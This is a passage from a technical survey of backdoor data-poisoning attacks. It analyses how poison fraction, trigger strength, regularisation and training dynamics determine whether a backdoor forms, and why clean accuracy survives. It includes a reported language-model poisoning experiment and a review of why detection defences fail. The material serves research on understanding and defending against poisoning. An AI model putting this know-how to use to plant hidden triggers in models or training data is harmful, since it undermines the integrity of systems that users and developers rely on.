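Not every result supports strong regularisation. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) solved a version of ridge regression exactly and found that a larger penalty makes the attack slightly more successful in some conditions.

Their model has p inputs and n training points, all drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution with variance 1 in every direction. Half of the points have the label +1 and half have −1, but the inputs carry no information about the label. The attacker takes a share φ of the whole dataset from class −1, adds a fixed vector of length α to each of those points and changes the label to +1. The solution depends on c, the limit of p/n as both grow. When points far outnumber inputs, c is close to zero and the weight along the trigger direction simplifies to

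trigger weight = αφ / (1 + λ + α²φ)

The weight equals a push, αφ, divided by a curvature. The curvature is the sum of the natural variation of the clean data along the trigger direction (1), the penalty (λ) and the poison's contribution (α²φ). The weight rises with φ and falls with λ, and in Granziol and Flynn's plot φ has a much larger effect than λ.

(The published formula has 2αφ in the numerator, which appears to be a mistake. It would give a triggered input a score approaching 2 as the trigger gets stronger, although the label to be fitted is 1. The proof removes a term on the grounds that the labels are balanced, but the attacker adds the trigger only to class −1, so the term remains. The paper's separate formula for the variance agrees with the smaller value. The factor doesn't change the direction of any effect.)

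A larger λ can help the attacker even though it shrinks the trigger weight, because it shrinks the noise in the other weights slightly more in proportion. The clean labels are random here, so the other weights contain only noise, and the trigger only has to stand out from it. The curvature is 1 + λ in the noise directions and 1 + λ + α²φ in the trigger direction, and a penalty shrinks weights proportionally more where the curvature is lower.

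For example, take c = 0.013, the value for MNIST, with φ = 1% and α = 3. Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers the trigger weight from 0.028 to 0.014 and the length of the noise from 0.114 to 0.057. On the corrected formula, the attack success rate then goes from about 76% to about 77%. (It would be 50% without any poison.)

In the two-input example the order of the curvatures is reversed. The class input has high curvature, the trigger has almost none apart from the penalty, and the trigger has to override a real signal, so the penalty weakens the backdoor much more than it reduces performance on the clean task. The two results are therefore compatible, and an analyst can judge which applies by comparing the curvature along the trigger with the curvature along whatever competes with it. Published attacks more often use triggers that are rare in clean data and compete against informative inputs, which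 favours the conclusion of Cinà and colleagues. But Granziol and Flynn report that a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 also behaved like their model at low poison fractions and normal learning rates, with a smaller penalty giving a lower success rate. The advice to regularise strongly is therefore not safe to apply to a deep network without testing it.

Granziol and Flynn also derive the trigger weight from a different starting point. Train a model on the poisoned data with the trigger input blanked out, then add that input back. Without a penalty, the new weight is

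new weight = (x · e) / (x · r)

Here x lists the trigger's value in every training example, e lists the errors the model makes with the trigger blanked out, and r is the part of x that the other inputs can't predict. The trigger gets a large weight if it correlates with errors that the other inputs can't explain, and poisoned labels create such errors.

In the two-input example, the blanked model has w₁ = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and its prediction is off by 1.9 on each poisoned example. Averaged over the dataset, x · e is 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 and x · r is 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.0475. Dividing the first by the second gives a new weight of 2, which the exact solution approaches as λ goes to zero.

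The researchers tested this on MNIST, with 10% of the data poisoned and a one-pixel trigger. They calculated that restoring the pixel would lower the mean squared error by 0.850429, and a full refit lowered it by 0.850399. With a 2 × 2 trigger, adding the pixels one at a time gave poor estimates of the individual weights. The first pixel already explained the poisoned labels, so the calculation gave the later ones little weight, but the refit gave all four the same weight. If several inputs always appear together, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and how that sum is divided depends on the training method.

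Because of the equal division, the attack success rate at test time rose with the number of trigger pixels present. One of the four pixels gave a rate of about 13%, two gave 48%, three gave 88% and all four gave 98%. With no trigger pixels, 1.4% of the images received the target label.

In the two-input example, the Hessian in the formula hardly reveals the poison. Leaving out the penalty, the largest curvature with respect to the weights rises from 0.95 to 1.003 when the poison is added. The curvature of the loss with respect to the inputs changes much more. For squared loss, this second Hessian is wwᵀ, the weight vector multiplied by its own transpose, and its largest eigenvalue, ρ², rises from 0.90 to 1.72.

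Granziol and Flynn found the same contrast in logistic regression on MNIST, where poisoning raised the largest curvature only slightly with respect to the weights but substantially with respect to the inputs. On CIFAR-10, the attack still worked at some poison fractions where the input curvature signal disappeared, so the absence of that signal is weak evidence that a model is clean.

### How well the estimates hold for deep networks

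Applying dw/dβ = −H⁻¹ φ∇L_poison directly to a network with ten million parameters would mean inverting a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, which is too large even to store. Software can instead compute the product of H with a vector without forming H, and repeat this until it has solved for the step. The formula's assumptions may still fail. Training often stops before the slope is zero. The loss may have zero curvature in some directions, which leaves H with no inverse, or negative curvature, which can make the formula point towards a higher loss. Because a network has many minima, retraining may also reach one that no continuous path from w(0) leads to.

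For their own networks, Cinà and colleagues measured the slope instead of estimating it with the formula. They trained each network with the poison at a small weight h, trained it again without the poison, and divided the difference in loss by h. They describe the analytical slope as unstable for deep networks, citing a 2021 paper by Basu, Pope and Feizi that found influence functions in deep learning to be fragile. They also use ρ and ν only for convex models, because a network weight's effect depends on its layer.

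They applied this to pretrained versions of ResNet18 and ResNet50, two widely used image networks, which they fine-tuned on all ten classes of Imagenette for 10 or 50 passes through the data.

| Network | Poison fraction | Passes | Slope, h = 0.01 | Slope, h = 1 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5% | 10 | 0.9955 | 0.9026 | 41.6% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 10 | 0.9965 | 0.9169 | 72.0% |
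| ResNet18 | 5% | 50 | 0.9986 | 0.9281 | 52.6% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 50 | 0.9992 | 0.9377 | 80.7% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 10 | 0.9955 | 0.9189 | 88.0% |
| ResNet50 | 15% | 10 | 0.9966 | 0.9231 | 94.4% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 50 | 0.9987 | 0.9384 | 88.9% |
| ResNet50 | 15% | 50 | 0.9992 | 0.9403 | 95.1% |

The slopes all lie between 0.90 and 1.00, while the attack success rate ranges from 42% to 95%. For ResNet18 with 10 passes, the slope at h = 0.01 is 0.9955 at both poison fractions, although the success rates are 41.6% and 88.0%. Even at h = 1, where the slope uses the fully poisoned network, ResNet18 with 5% poison and 50 passes has a higher slope than with 15% and 10 passes, but its success rate is 35 points lower. Cinà and colleagues reasonably take the high slopes as a sign that the networks are very vulnerable, but in these results the slope doesn't reliably distinguish more vulnerable networks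 from less vulnerable ones.

Part of the reason is the arctangent, which squeezes all large values towards 1. Undoing it recovers the loss curve. In the first row of the table, the loss on triggered images fell by 1.4 when the poison had 1% of its weight, and by 6.5 when it had all of it. A straight line drawn from the first measurement would predict a fall of 141. Across the eight networks, the same extrapolation overshoots by a factor of between 18 and 78, far more than in any row of the two-input table. (The paper also lists slopes for h = 0.2, but two of the ResNet50 values imply that the loss fell by 22 and 44 and then rose again, so they are probably misprints.)

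Judging by these numbers, a first-order estimate for a network can show that the poison lowers the loss on triggered inputs and that the response begins at a very low weight. It cannot give the size of the final shift or the attack success rate. Training the network with and without the suspect data is a more reliable way to measure those. Neither paper calculates the parameter shift of a deep network or tests such an estimate on a large language model, and Granziol and Flynn state that their theory does not extend to deep architectures.

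In their CIFAR-10 results, the attack's success also depended on the learning rate. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 2.4% at a learning rate of 0.01 and 77.2% at 0.03. The run with the lower learning rate also learned the ordinary task less well, but the gap was much smaller, with clean accuracy of 84.9% against 88.9%. No formula for the minimum can capture the learning rate's effect, because the learning rate does not appear in F or H. It affects only the path that training takes through the parameters and how far along that path it gets.

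## Following the parameters during training

Real training runs stop after a set number of steps, and a backdoor may not have formed by then. To find out when the poisoned data takes effect, an analyst has to follow the training trajectory, the sequence of parameter values from the start of training to the end.

### Splitting the gradient step

Suppose a batch of b examples contains j poisoned ones. The update in stochastic gradient descent then splits into a clean part and a poisoned part:

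w ← w − η [ (1 − j/b) g_clean + (j/b) g_poison + λw ]

Here g_clean is the average gradient of the clean examples in the batch, and g_poison is the average gradient of the poisoned ones. Over many batches, j/b averages φ, which gives back the gradient of the two-part objective. In a single batch it can be quite different. With 1% poison and batches of 128, a batch holds 1.28 poisoned examples on average. The chance that it holds none is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%, and about 14% of batches hold three or more. In Turner and colleagues' attack with 75 poisoned images, about 93% of the batches would have contained no poison. (Such gaps matter if, as one hypothesis has it, a backdoor needs a minimum number of sequential steps with poison in them.)

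These rare pushes can still add up, because they all point the same way. Suppose every poisoned example pushes the parameters by 1 along the trigger direction. Suppose also that every clean example pushes them by 1 forwards or backwards at random, because the clean task has nothing to do with the trigger. After T steps the poisoned pushes add up to about φT, while the clean pushes mostly cancel and leave a remainder of typical size √(T/b). For φ = 1% and b = 128, in units of the learning rate:

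| Steps | Sum of the poisoned pushes | Typical remainder of the clean pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9 |

The poison's contribution exceeds the clean remainder after about 78 steps, when the model has processed 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. In general, this takes about 1/φ² examples. It takes fewer if clean inputs vary little along the trigger direction, and in the earlier corner-pixel example it happens immediately.

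The growth slows as the model fits the poisoned examples. If the clean task depends on the trigger direction, the clean gradients pull the parameters back instead of cancelling out.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports measurements from real networks that fit this picture. One is the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which is high when examples push a parameter in the same direction. It stayed high for longer on poisoned images than on clean ones. The network also rarely forgot a poisoned image, where forgetting means classifying it as the attacker wanted after one pass through the data but not after the next. With more poison or a stronger trigger, the gradients from the poisoned images became smaller. *BackdoorBench* attributes this to the network fitting such images sooner, after which little error remains to produce a gradient.

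### When the two-input model learns the trigger

The linear model with two inputs makes the timing exact. As before, 5% of the training points are class −1 points with the trigger and the label +1. This time there is no regularisation, and input 2 equals the trigger strength α when the trigger is present:

F = 0.95 · ½(1 − w₁)² + 0.05 · ½(1 + w₁ − αw₂)²

The minimum is at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2/α. There, a clean point of class +1 and a class −1 point with the trigger both have a score of +1. This holds for every α, so training always ends with an equally strong backdoor if it runs for long enough, and α affects only how long that takes.

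That time depends on the Hessian, whose rows are (1, −0.05α) and (−0.05α, 0.05α²). Each training step multiplies the distance to the minimum along each eigenvector, or mode, by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the mode's curvature. A mode with curvature 0.05 therefore takes about 20 times as long as one with curvature 1. The table gives the two curvatures and the step at which each score gets halfway to its final value. Training starts from zero weights with a learning rate of 0.01 and uses the whole dataset at every step.

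| α | φα² | Curvatures of the modes | Clean score reaches ½ | Triggered score reaches ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 and 0.05 | Step 81 | Step 2,861 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.40 and 0.85 | Step 78 | Step 126 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.06 and 0.94 | Step 75 | Step 18 |

At strength 1, the slow mode consists almost entirely of the trigger weight, so the model learns the trigger long after it learns the class. At strength 5, both modes mix the two weights, and the model learns the trigger and the class at about the same time. At strength 10, the fast mode consists mostly of the trigger weight, so the model learns the trigger before the class.

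Which case occurs depends on φα², the curvature that the poison creates along the trigger weight. One factor of α comes from the gradient, which is proportional to the input, and the other comes from the score, which multiplies the weight by the input. The model learns the trigger late if φα² is far below the curvature along the class input, which is 1 here, and early if it is far above 1. An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison can therefore compensate with a trigger ten times as strong. With φ = 0.05% and α = 10, φα² is again 0.05, and the trigger starts to change the model's answer at about step 1,440, compared with step 1,398 in the first row of the table.

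Before that step, a tester could easily misread the first row. The triggered score initially falls to about −0.65 at step 244, because the model is learning the class and the trigger weight has barely grown. At step 1,000 the clean score is 0.93 and the triggered score is still −0.21, so a tester who stopped training there and tried the trigger would find no backdoor. With a learning rate of 0.03 instead of 0.01, the triggered score at step 1,000 would be +0.53 and the backdoor would work. This may partly explain why Granziol and Flynn's attack succeeded far more often at the higher learning rate, although a 110-layer network may also reach a different minimum when the learning rate changes.

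For a quadratic loss, stopping training early, after T steps, has roughly the same effect as a regularisation penalty with λ = 1/(ηT). At step 1,398, this gives λ = 0.07, close to the threshold of 0.056 above which the penalty prevented this backdoor in the earlier calculation.

The rule assumes that the inputs to the linear model stay fixed, but a network's internal features also adapt to the data (feature learning). *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a small model exactly and finds that attack success depends on φα² without feature learning but on φα⁴ with it. This result describes the fitted minimum and gives no learning times, but it suggests that a network may learn a strong trigger sooner than φα² predicts.

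### Which backdoors networks learn early

The best-known evidence for early learning comes from Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They described training on poisoned data as learning a clean task and a backdoor task at once, the same split as in the two-part objective. To compare the two tasks, they ran the same experiment for each of nine attacks: they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, trained a small image network, and plotted the average loss separately for clean and poisoned training images.

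In all nine cases the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones during the first few passes through the data. For six attacks it was almost zero after two passes. The three exceptions were SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern to correctly labelled images, and two attacks designed around the network's internal features. Li and colleagues also found that the loss fell faster with more poison, as φα² would predict.

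They concluded that the network learns stronger attacks faster, but the evidence for that is weaker. Eight of the nine attacks had success rates between 99.1% and 100%, so they are hard to rank by strength. The comparison rests mostly on the ninth, which had a success rate of 88.5% and which the network learned slowly. "Strong" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a high success rate after training or a large change to the input, and α refers only to the change to the input.

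*BackdoorBench* repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with several poison fractions and trigger strengths. In most cases the loss again fell faster on the poisoned images, especially with more poison or a stronger trigger. But with the BadNets patch, the loss on the poisoned training images was no lower than on clean ones, even though the attack success rate on test images was far above the clean accuracy. *BackdoorBench* suggests that random cropping during training sometimes removed the small patch. An image that has lost its patch but kept the attacker's label is mislabelled, so its loss stays high however well the network has learned the trigger. Li and colleagues had switched such transformations off for the attacks. The average loss on the poisoned training images is therefore an unreliable measure of how well the network has learned the backdoor, and the attack success rate on separate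 test images is a better one.

Correctly labelled poison causes a different problem. *BackdoorBench* tested Li and colleagues' procedure against Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, using it to pick out the 500 training images with the lowest loss early in training. With 10% poison all 500 were poisoned, and with 5% none were. The procedure modifies the loss to keep clean images from being fitted too well, so these results don't come from ordinary training. Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10. If the benchmark's percentages refer to the whole training set, then at 10% every image of the target class carried the trigger, and the trigger alone predicted the label perfectly. At 5% half of the class had no trigger, so the network still had to learn what the class looks like, and the undistorted images were probably easier to fit than the poisoned ones.

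In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the network's last hidden layer instead of its loss. They estimated the mutual information between the input image and that layer, which measures how much the layer's values reveal about the image. They also plotted those values at several stages of training to see which images the network grouped together. They scored six attacks this way but published how the scores changed during training for only four. The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and poisoned 10% of the training images, or 2.5% for the clean-label attack (reported as 25% of the target class).

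The BadNets images formed a group of their own early in training. Later the group split into smaller ones, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the network keeping information about the original pictures as well as the patch. Images with a blended pattern also separated early, but the network kept little except the trigger, and the mutual information for them fell almost to zero. The other two attacks behaved differently:

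| Attack | Change to the image | Loss on poisoned training images (Li and colleagues) | Last hidden layer (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | Near zero after two passes | Separate group early |
| Blend | Faint pattern over the whole image | Near zero after two passes | Separate group early |
| Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack | Distortion and a pattern, correct label | Near zero after two passes | Scattered at first, then merges with the target class |
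| WaNet | Slight warping | No result | Mixed with clean images at first, separates later |
| SIG | Faint waves, correct label | Above zero after two passes | No result |

Liu and colleagues conclude that backdoor images in general have an accelerated early phase, but they report that WaNet's warped images stayed mixed with clean ones in that phase and separated only later. Their measurements also call for caution, because the plots flatten hundreds of dimensions into two, which can exaggerate or hide a gap between groups, and the estimates of mutual information required adding random noise to the network. A separate group of backdoor images also doesn't prove that the trigger already changes the network's answer.

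The seemingly contradictory results for the clean-label attack come from different amounts of poison and different measurements. A low loss on a correctly labelled image doesn't show that the network has learned the trigger unless researchers also measure the loss with the pattern removed, as Turner and colleagues did. Neither Li and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report doing this at each stage of training, so it remains uncertain when a network learns this backdoor.

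Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) find in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* that poisoned images are generally easier to learn. But after training, the loss on some clean images was as low as on poisoned ones, which limits detectors that rely on loss histories. Li and colleagues had already noticed this overlap after about 20 passes through the training data. Poisoned images are therefore learned faster only on average, and the gap in loss disappears as the network fits the clean data.

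A higher poisoned fraction φ does not always make a backdoor easier to learn. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a counterexample in language models. A teacher model answered in German and generated number sequences for a user named Michael. A student model fine-tuned on a few thousand of these sequences alone kept answering in English. When the same sequences were mixed with ordinary ones generated for other users, the student answered in German if the prompt contained the name Michael and in English for other names. Lowering φ from 100% therefore created the backdoor. The experiment compares finished models and uses an unusual kind of poison that contains no German, so it does not show how fast a network learns a patch on a stop sign.

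Early learning is therefore a good description of conspicuous triggers with altered labels when poison is plentiful. It's a poor assumption for warped or correctly labelled images, and it needs testing before it is applied to small poison fractions. Most of the measurements above used 10% poison. At 0.1%, with the same trigger, φα² is a hundred times smaller, which is enough to make the two-input model learn the trigger last instead of first. Liu and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend beyond convolutional image networks to language models.

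### Measuring the shift with paired runs

To measure what the poison does over time, an analyst trains two models that differ only in the poison and subtracts their parameters at each step t:

Δw(t) = w_poison(t) − w_clean(t)

The two runs have to share their starting parameters, the order of examples, and the random numbers for everything else, such as cropping. Order alone can affect what a model learns, and an attacker can exploit this without changing any data.

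Using the same random seed isn't always enough to make the clean and poisoned runs comparable. If the attacker added 500 examples to 50,000, the clean dataset is shorter, and the same seed will shuffle it into a different order. The number of steps per pass also changes, which alters any learning-rate schedule that counts passes. It's simpler to keep both datasets at 50,500 by filling the 500 places in the clean one with the unaltered originals of the poisoned examples, correctly labelled. Comparing the two runs then measures the effect of the trigger and the label, without the effect of a larger dataset. Some hardware also adds numbers in a varying order, so even identical runs drift apart through rounding. Running the clean version twice with the same seed shows how large that drift is.

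*What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) uses a paired design. Two models start from the same clean network and use the same stream of random numbers, so they receive the same clean images and the same triggers in the same order. Only the labels on the triggered images differ. Training runs proportionally longer when there are more triggers, so that each trigger appears about 16,000 times. Comparing the two models isolates the effect of the labels, but it doesn't measure the total effect of the poison, because both models train on triggered images.

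Pairing helps because chance affects both runs in a similar way. Suppose the score on triggered inputs varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, and poison raises it by 0.05. The difference between two unrelated runs has a standard deviation of 0.14, which hides the effect. If pairing makes the two scores correlate at 0.99, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.10 × √(2 × 0.01), or 0.014. One pair is then as informative as about 100 unpaired comparisons. (These figures are invented, and in a deep network the correlation is likely to fall as training goes on.)

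An analyst also needs clean runs with other seeds to learn how far apart models end up without any poison. If the poisoned model differs from its clean partner by less than two clean models differ from each other, the poison may still have planted a backdoor, but the size of the shift won't reveal it. Repeating both the poisoned and clean runs with several seeds separates the part of the shift that recurs from the part that depends on chance. Another useful control replaces the same 500 examples with other clean ones, to measure how far the parameters move when that much data changes, even harmlessly.

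### Why distance between weights misleads

The length of a shift, ‖Δw‖, is a poor measure of the backdoor's strength. In the two-input model without regularisation, the poison moves the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 2/α). That is a distance of 2 at strength α = 1 and 0.2 at α = 10, although the backdoors are equally strong. Length is even less informative for deep networks, because different weights can compute exactly the same function.

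In a hidden layer with two neurons, one might have an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the other 1 and −2. Swapping the two neurons doesn't change the output, but it changes the weight vector from (3, 1, 1, −2) to (1, −2, 3, 1). The distance between these vectors is 5.1, which is more than the length of the original vector, 3.9. Two runs with different starting parameters can easily learn similar neurons in different positions. Matching up the neurons before comparing the weights removes some of this difference.

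Rescaling has a similar effect. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 doesn't change the output. For the neuron with weights 3 and 1, this gives 30 and 0.1, which is a distance of about 27 from the original weights. Growth in a layer's weights could therefore come from a change in the relative scale of the layers instead of a backdoor.

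Paired runs start with their neurons in the same places and at the same scale, so neither problem is serious at the beginning. But the runs can diverge, because gradient descent increases small differences between them in directions where the loss curves downwards. With a curvature of −1 and a learning rate of 0.01, a difference grows by 1% per step, which would make it about 21,000 times larger if that lasted for 1,000 steps. A single poisoned batch or a rounding error could then lead to a large distance that has little to do with the trigger. Late in training, ‖Δw‖ mixes the direct effect of the poison with this amplification, which is another reason to run the control with replaced clean examples.

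It's safer to compare the models' outputs. At each saved checkpoint, an analyst can run both models on the same clean and triggered test inputs, then plot the difference in scores alongside the spread between clean models trained with different seeds. Scores are better than success rates here because they change before the answer does, as in the first row of the time-course table. The checkpoints should be close together at the start, since two passes over the training data were enough for most of the attacks Li and colleagues tested.

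To connect the scores back to the parameters, an analyst can use the split gradient step. For a small learning rate, one step changes the loss on triggered test inputs, measured against the attacker's label, by about

−η ∇L_trig · [ (1 − j/b) g_clean + (j/b) g_poison + λw ]

where ∇L_trig is the gradient of that loss. Each term is the contribution of one part of the step, and adding the terms up over training gives separate totals for the clean data, the poison and the penalty. Comparing the sum with the actual change in the loss tests the approximation. In the two-input model at strength 1, the clean data raise the loss on triggered inputs by 0.0095 in the first step, and the poison lowers it by 0.0010. By step 1,000 the clean data raise it by only 0.0008 per step, because the model has nearly fitted them, and the poison lowers it by 0.0015.

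## Finding where the change sits and why clean accuracy survives

A parameter change large enough to plant a backdoor usually does little damage to a model's performance on clean inputs, even though clean and triggered inputs pass through the same parameters. The reasons for this also affect where in a network an analyst should look for the change.

### Excess capacity

A backdoored model may keep its clean accuracy because it has more capacity than the clean task needs. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalises this idea as "memorisation capacity" for classifiers with two labels. The definition applies to a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, that includes a classifier h* with the correct answer for every input. The family can memorise k separate groups of inputs if, for every way of labelling each group +1 or −1, it includes a classifier that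 gives each group its assigned label and still agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1. The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which such groups exist.

For backdoors, Manoj and Blum count only groups that an attacker can create by adding a permitted trigger to inputs outside the target class. The trigger must leave the true label unchanged, as a sticker on a stop sign does. They prove that an attack exists if this capacity is at least one. With enough poisoned examples, a learner that minimises its training error will very probably give the target label to nearly all triggered inputs, however many clean examples the training set contains. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet their conditions, one of which is that some classifier in the family fits the clean and poisoned data without error.

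In the linear case, if each input consists of d numbers but all clean inputs lie in an s-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least d − s. For example, suppose two sensors always give the same reading in clean data, and the label is +1 for positive readings and −1 for negative ones. Here d = 2 and s = 1. The weights (1 + c, 1 − c) classify the clean data correctly for any c, because the score of a clean input (x, x) is always 2x.

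Suppose the trigger adds 1 to the first reading and subtracts 1 from the second. It turns (−1, −1) into (0, −2), which has a score of 2c − 2. At c = 0 the model still outputs −1, but at c = 2 the score is +2 and the backdoor works. All the clean scores are unchanged. The trigger only needs to produce a combination of readings that never occurs in clean data, and neither reading has to be unusual on its own.

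Peinemann and colleagues prove that training a linear model produces this exact agreement on clean inputs if the poisoned example lies entirely outside the clean subspace. The objective then splits into one part that depends only on the weights inside the subspace and another that depends only on the weights outside it. A photograph with a sticker doesn't meet this condition, because it also contains an ordinary picture. The poison in the earlier two-input example also overlapped the clean subspace, so it lowered the class weight slightly.

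An attacker doesn't need to know the clean subspace. Manoj and Blum show that a random direction very probably works if d is large enough compared with s and a margin separates the classes. On average, a fraction s/d of a random vector's squared length lies in the subspace. With s = 50 and d = 5,000, that is 1%, so the part of the vector inside the subspace is about a tenth as long as the whole vector.

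A linear classifier also has zero capacity when clean data fill a convex region of the input space, because changing its answer at one point also changes it in a small area around that point, where some clean inputs lie. More flexible classifiers can avoid this. Manoj and Blum consider classifiers of numbers between 0 and 1 that may switch their answer a limited number of times. If the limit is ten and the clean task needs four switches, six are spare. Reversing the answer at a single point takes two switches, and a clean input has no chance of hitting that point exactly, so the capacity is at least three even though clean data cover the whole range.

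The explanation is powerful because it assumes almost nothing about how training works, but for the same reason it is little help in predicting which backdoors training will produce. Turner and colleagues mostly failed to plant a backdoor with undistorted, correctly labelled images, although their mislabelled images showed that the network could represent one. The explanation also requires perfect agreement on clean data, so it doesn't cover attacks that lower accuracy by half a percentage point.

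### Directions that clean data barely use

Real data usually vary at least a little in every direction. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear classifiers for two classes with bell-shaped distributions that can be wider in some directions than in others. It proves that, for squared loss, a trigger of a given strength has the most influence in the direction where clean data vary least, as long as the trigger barely overlaps with the difference between the classes. This is a statistical version of the curvature argument.

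Their formula for clean accuracy shows why the damage is small:

clean accuracy = Φ(w·μ / √(wᵀCw))

Here μ is the mean of the +1 class (the other class has mean −μ), C is the covariance matrix of each class, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the model has weight h along the trigger direction and clean data have variance s² along it, that direction adds s²h² to the variance under the root. When s² is tiny, h can be large while barely lowering clean accuracy.

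For two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison, Flynn and colleagues calculate that the trigger contributes less than 0.5% of the variance of the scores. About 80% comes from the weights that separate the classes and 20% from noise due to limited data. At a clean accuracy of 80%, removing 0.5% of the variance would raise accuracy by only about 0.06 percentage points. The poison also lowers accuracy somewhat by shrinking w·μ. They also found that a ResNet-18 trained on the same two classes was most vulnerable to triggers in low-variance directions, so the pattern isn't limited to linear models.

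### The trigger as one more feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger can be something that already appears in the clean data. Hats, for example, appear in ordinary ImageNet photographs. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model's prediction towards "cat". Even without an attacker, adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model trained on the original ImageNet predict "tennis ball", because of what the photographs in that class look like.

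Clean accuracy then stays high because the feature is rare. Suppose hats appear in 0.2% of clean test images. Even if the model misclassified all of those images as cats, its clean accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

It follows that nobody can detect poison from the data alone without assuming something about the trigger or the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume and give a way for each assumption to fail:

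| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal features | Some attacks produce no such separation |
| The trigger is small or has a particular structure | A hat is neither small nor artificial |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones | Correctly labelled poison can help |
| Features with many clean examples are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

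*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also treats separate groups as a tendency with known exceptions, and attributes it to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue instead of the content.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average margin on examples with a given feature when the training set contains k other examples with that feature. The margin is how far the score for an example's label in the dataset exceeds the highest score for any other label. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more example. To measure it, they poisoned CIFAR-10 in eight ways and, for each, trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of the data. In the example they plot, the margins on poisoned images rose with the number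 of poisoned images in the training set, while the margins on clean images stayed flat. This is direct evidence that the backdoor grew stronger without affecting the clean task.

In seven of the eight settings, the estimated strength was higher for a random poisoned image than for a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, with 5% altered-label poison, the figure was 60.9%. Each half of the dataset in that setting contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and the networks had learned the trigger so well that one more poisoned image made no difference. A lot of poison can therefore make a strong trigger look weak. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead of half, the figure rose to 99.3%.

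These rankings used the true list of poisoned images, so they test the assumption and not a usable detector. The researchers' detector, which has to search for the images, had figures ranging from 74.4% to 95.5%. The tennis ball also remains a problem, because looking for strong features doesn't reveal whether somebody planted them. But the argument applies to an analyst who has only the dataset. An analyst who knows which source supplied the suspect images can train with and without them, which separates a planted feature from one the model would have learned from the rest of the data.

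### Nearly perpendicular gradients

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, explain the coexistence of the two tasks through the directions of the gradients. They treat poisoned training as two stages, in which the network learns the backdoor first and most of the clean task afterwards. Let w_b be the parameters after the backdoor stage and w_c the parameters after the clean stage. If the network behaves almost linearly in its parameters between the two (the lazy regime), its output on a triggered input x is

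f(x; w_c) ≈ f(x; w_b) + ∇f(x; w_b) · (w_c − w_b)

If the gradient is perpendicular to the movement w_c − w_b, the last term is zero and the clean stage leaves the backdoor intact. Likewise, if the poison moves the parameters in a direction perpendicular to the gradients of the clean outputs, those outputs don't change.

Zhang and colleagues scored 14 attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and counted an angle of about 70° as perpendicular. For BadNets, they compared ordinary poisoned training with a version actually split into two stages, in which the model trained for ten passes over the poisoned dataset and then on clean data alone.

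| Training | Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Angle | Linearity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data throughout | First, 10 passes | 71% | 100% | 72° | 0.99 |
| Poisoned data throughout | Second, 100 passes | 94% | 100% | 79° | 0.99 |
| Poisoned data, then clean data only | First, 10 passes | 73% | 100% | 71° | 0.92 |
| Poisoned data, then clean data only | Second, 100 passes | 91% | 100% | 73° | 0.94 |

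The most informative result is in the bottom row, where the backdoor survived 100 passes without any poison. Clean accuracy rose by 18 points over those passes, so the parameters were certainly still changing.

However, 70° is a loose threshold for calling gradients perpendicular. The cosine of 70° is 0.34, whereas two random directions in a space of ten million parameters typically have a cosine of about 0.0003. The gradients in the table therefore overlap far more than random directions would, and "perpendicular" here means that the tasks interfere weakly. The two-stage description also fits some attacks better than others, since not every network learns the trigger early.

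The two-input model without regularisation shows that a right angle isn't necessary either. The score of a triggered point of class −1 is αw₂ − w₁, so its gradient is (−1, α), while clean training moves the weights along (1, 0). The angle between these directions is 135° at α = 1, 101° at α = 5 and 96° at α = 10. The tasks conflict strongly at α = 1, but training still produced a working backdoor. A stronger trigger brings the gradients closer to a right angle and reduces interference during training.

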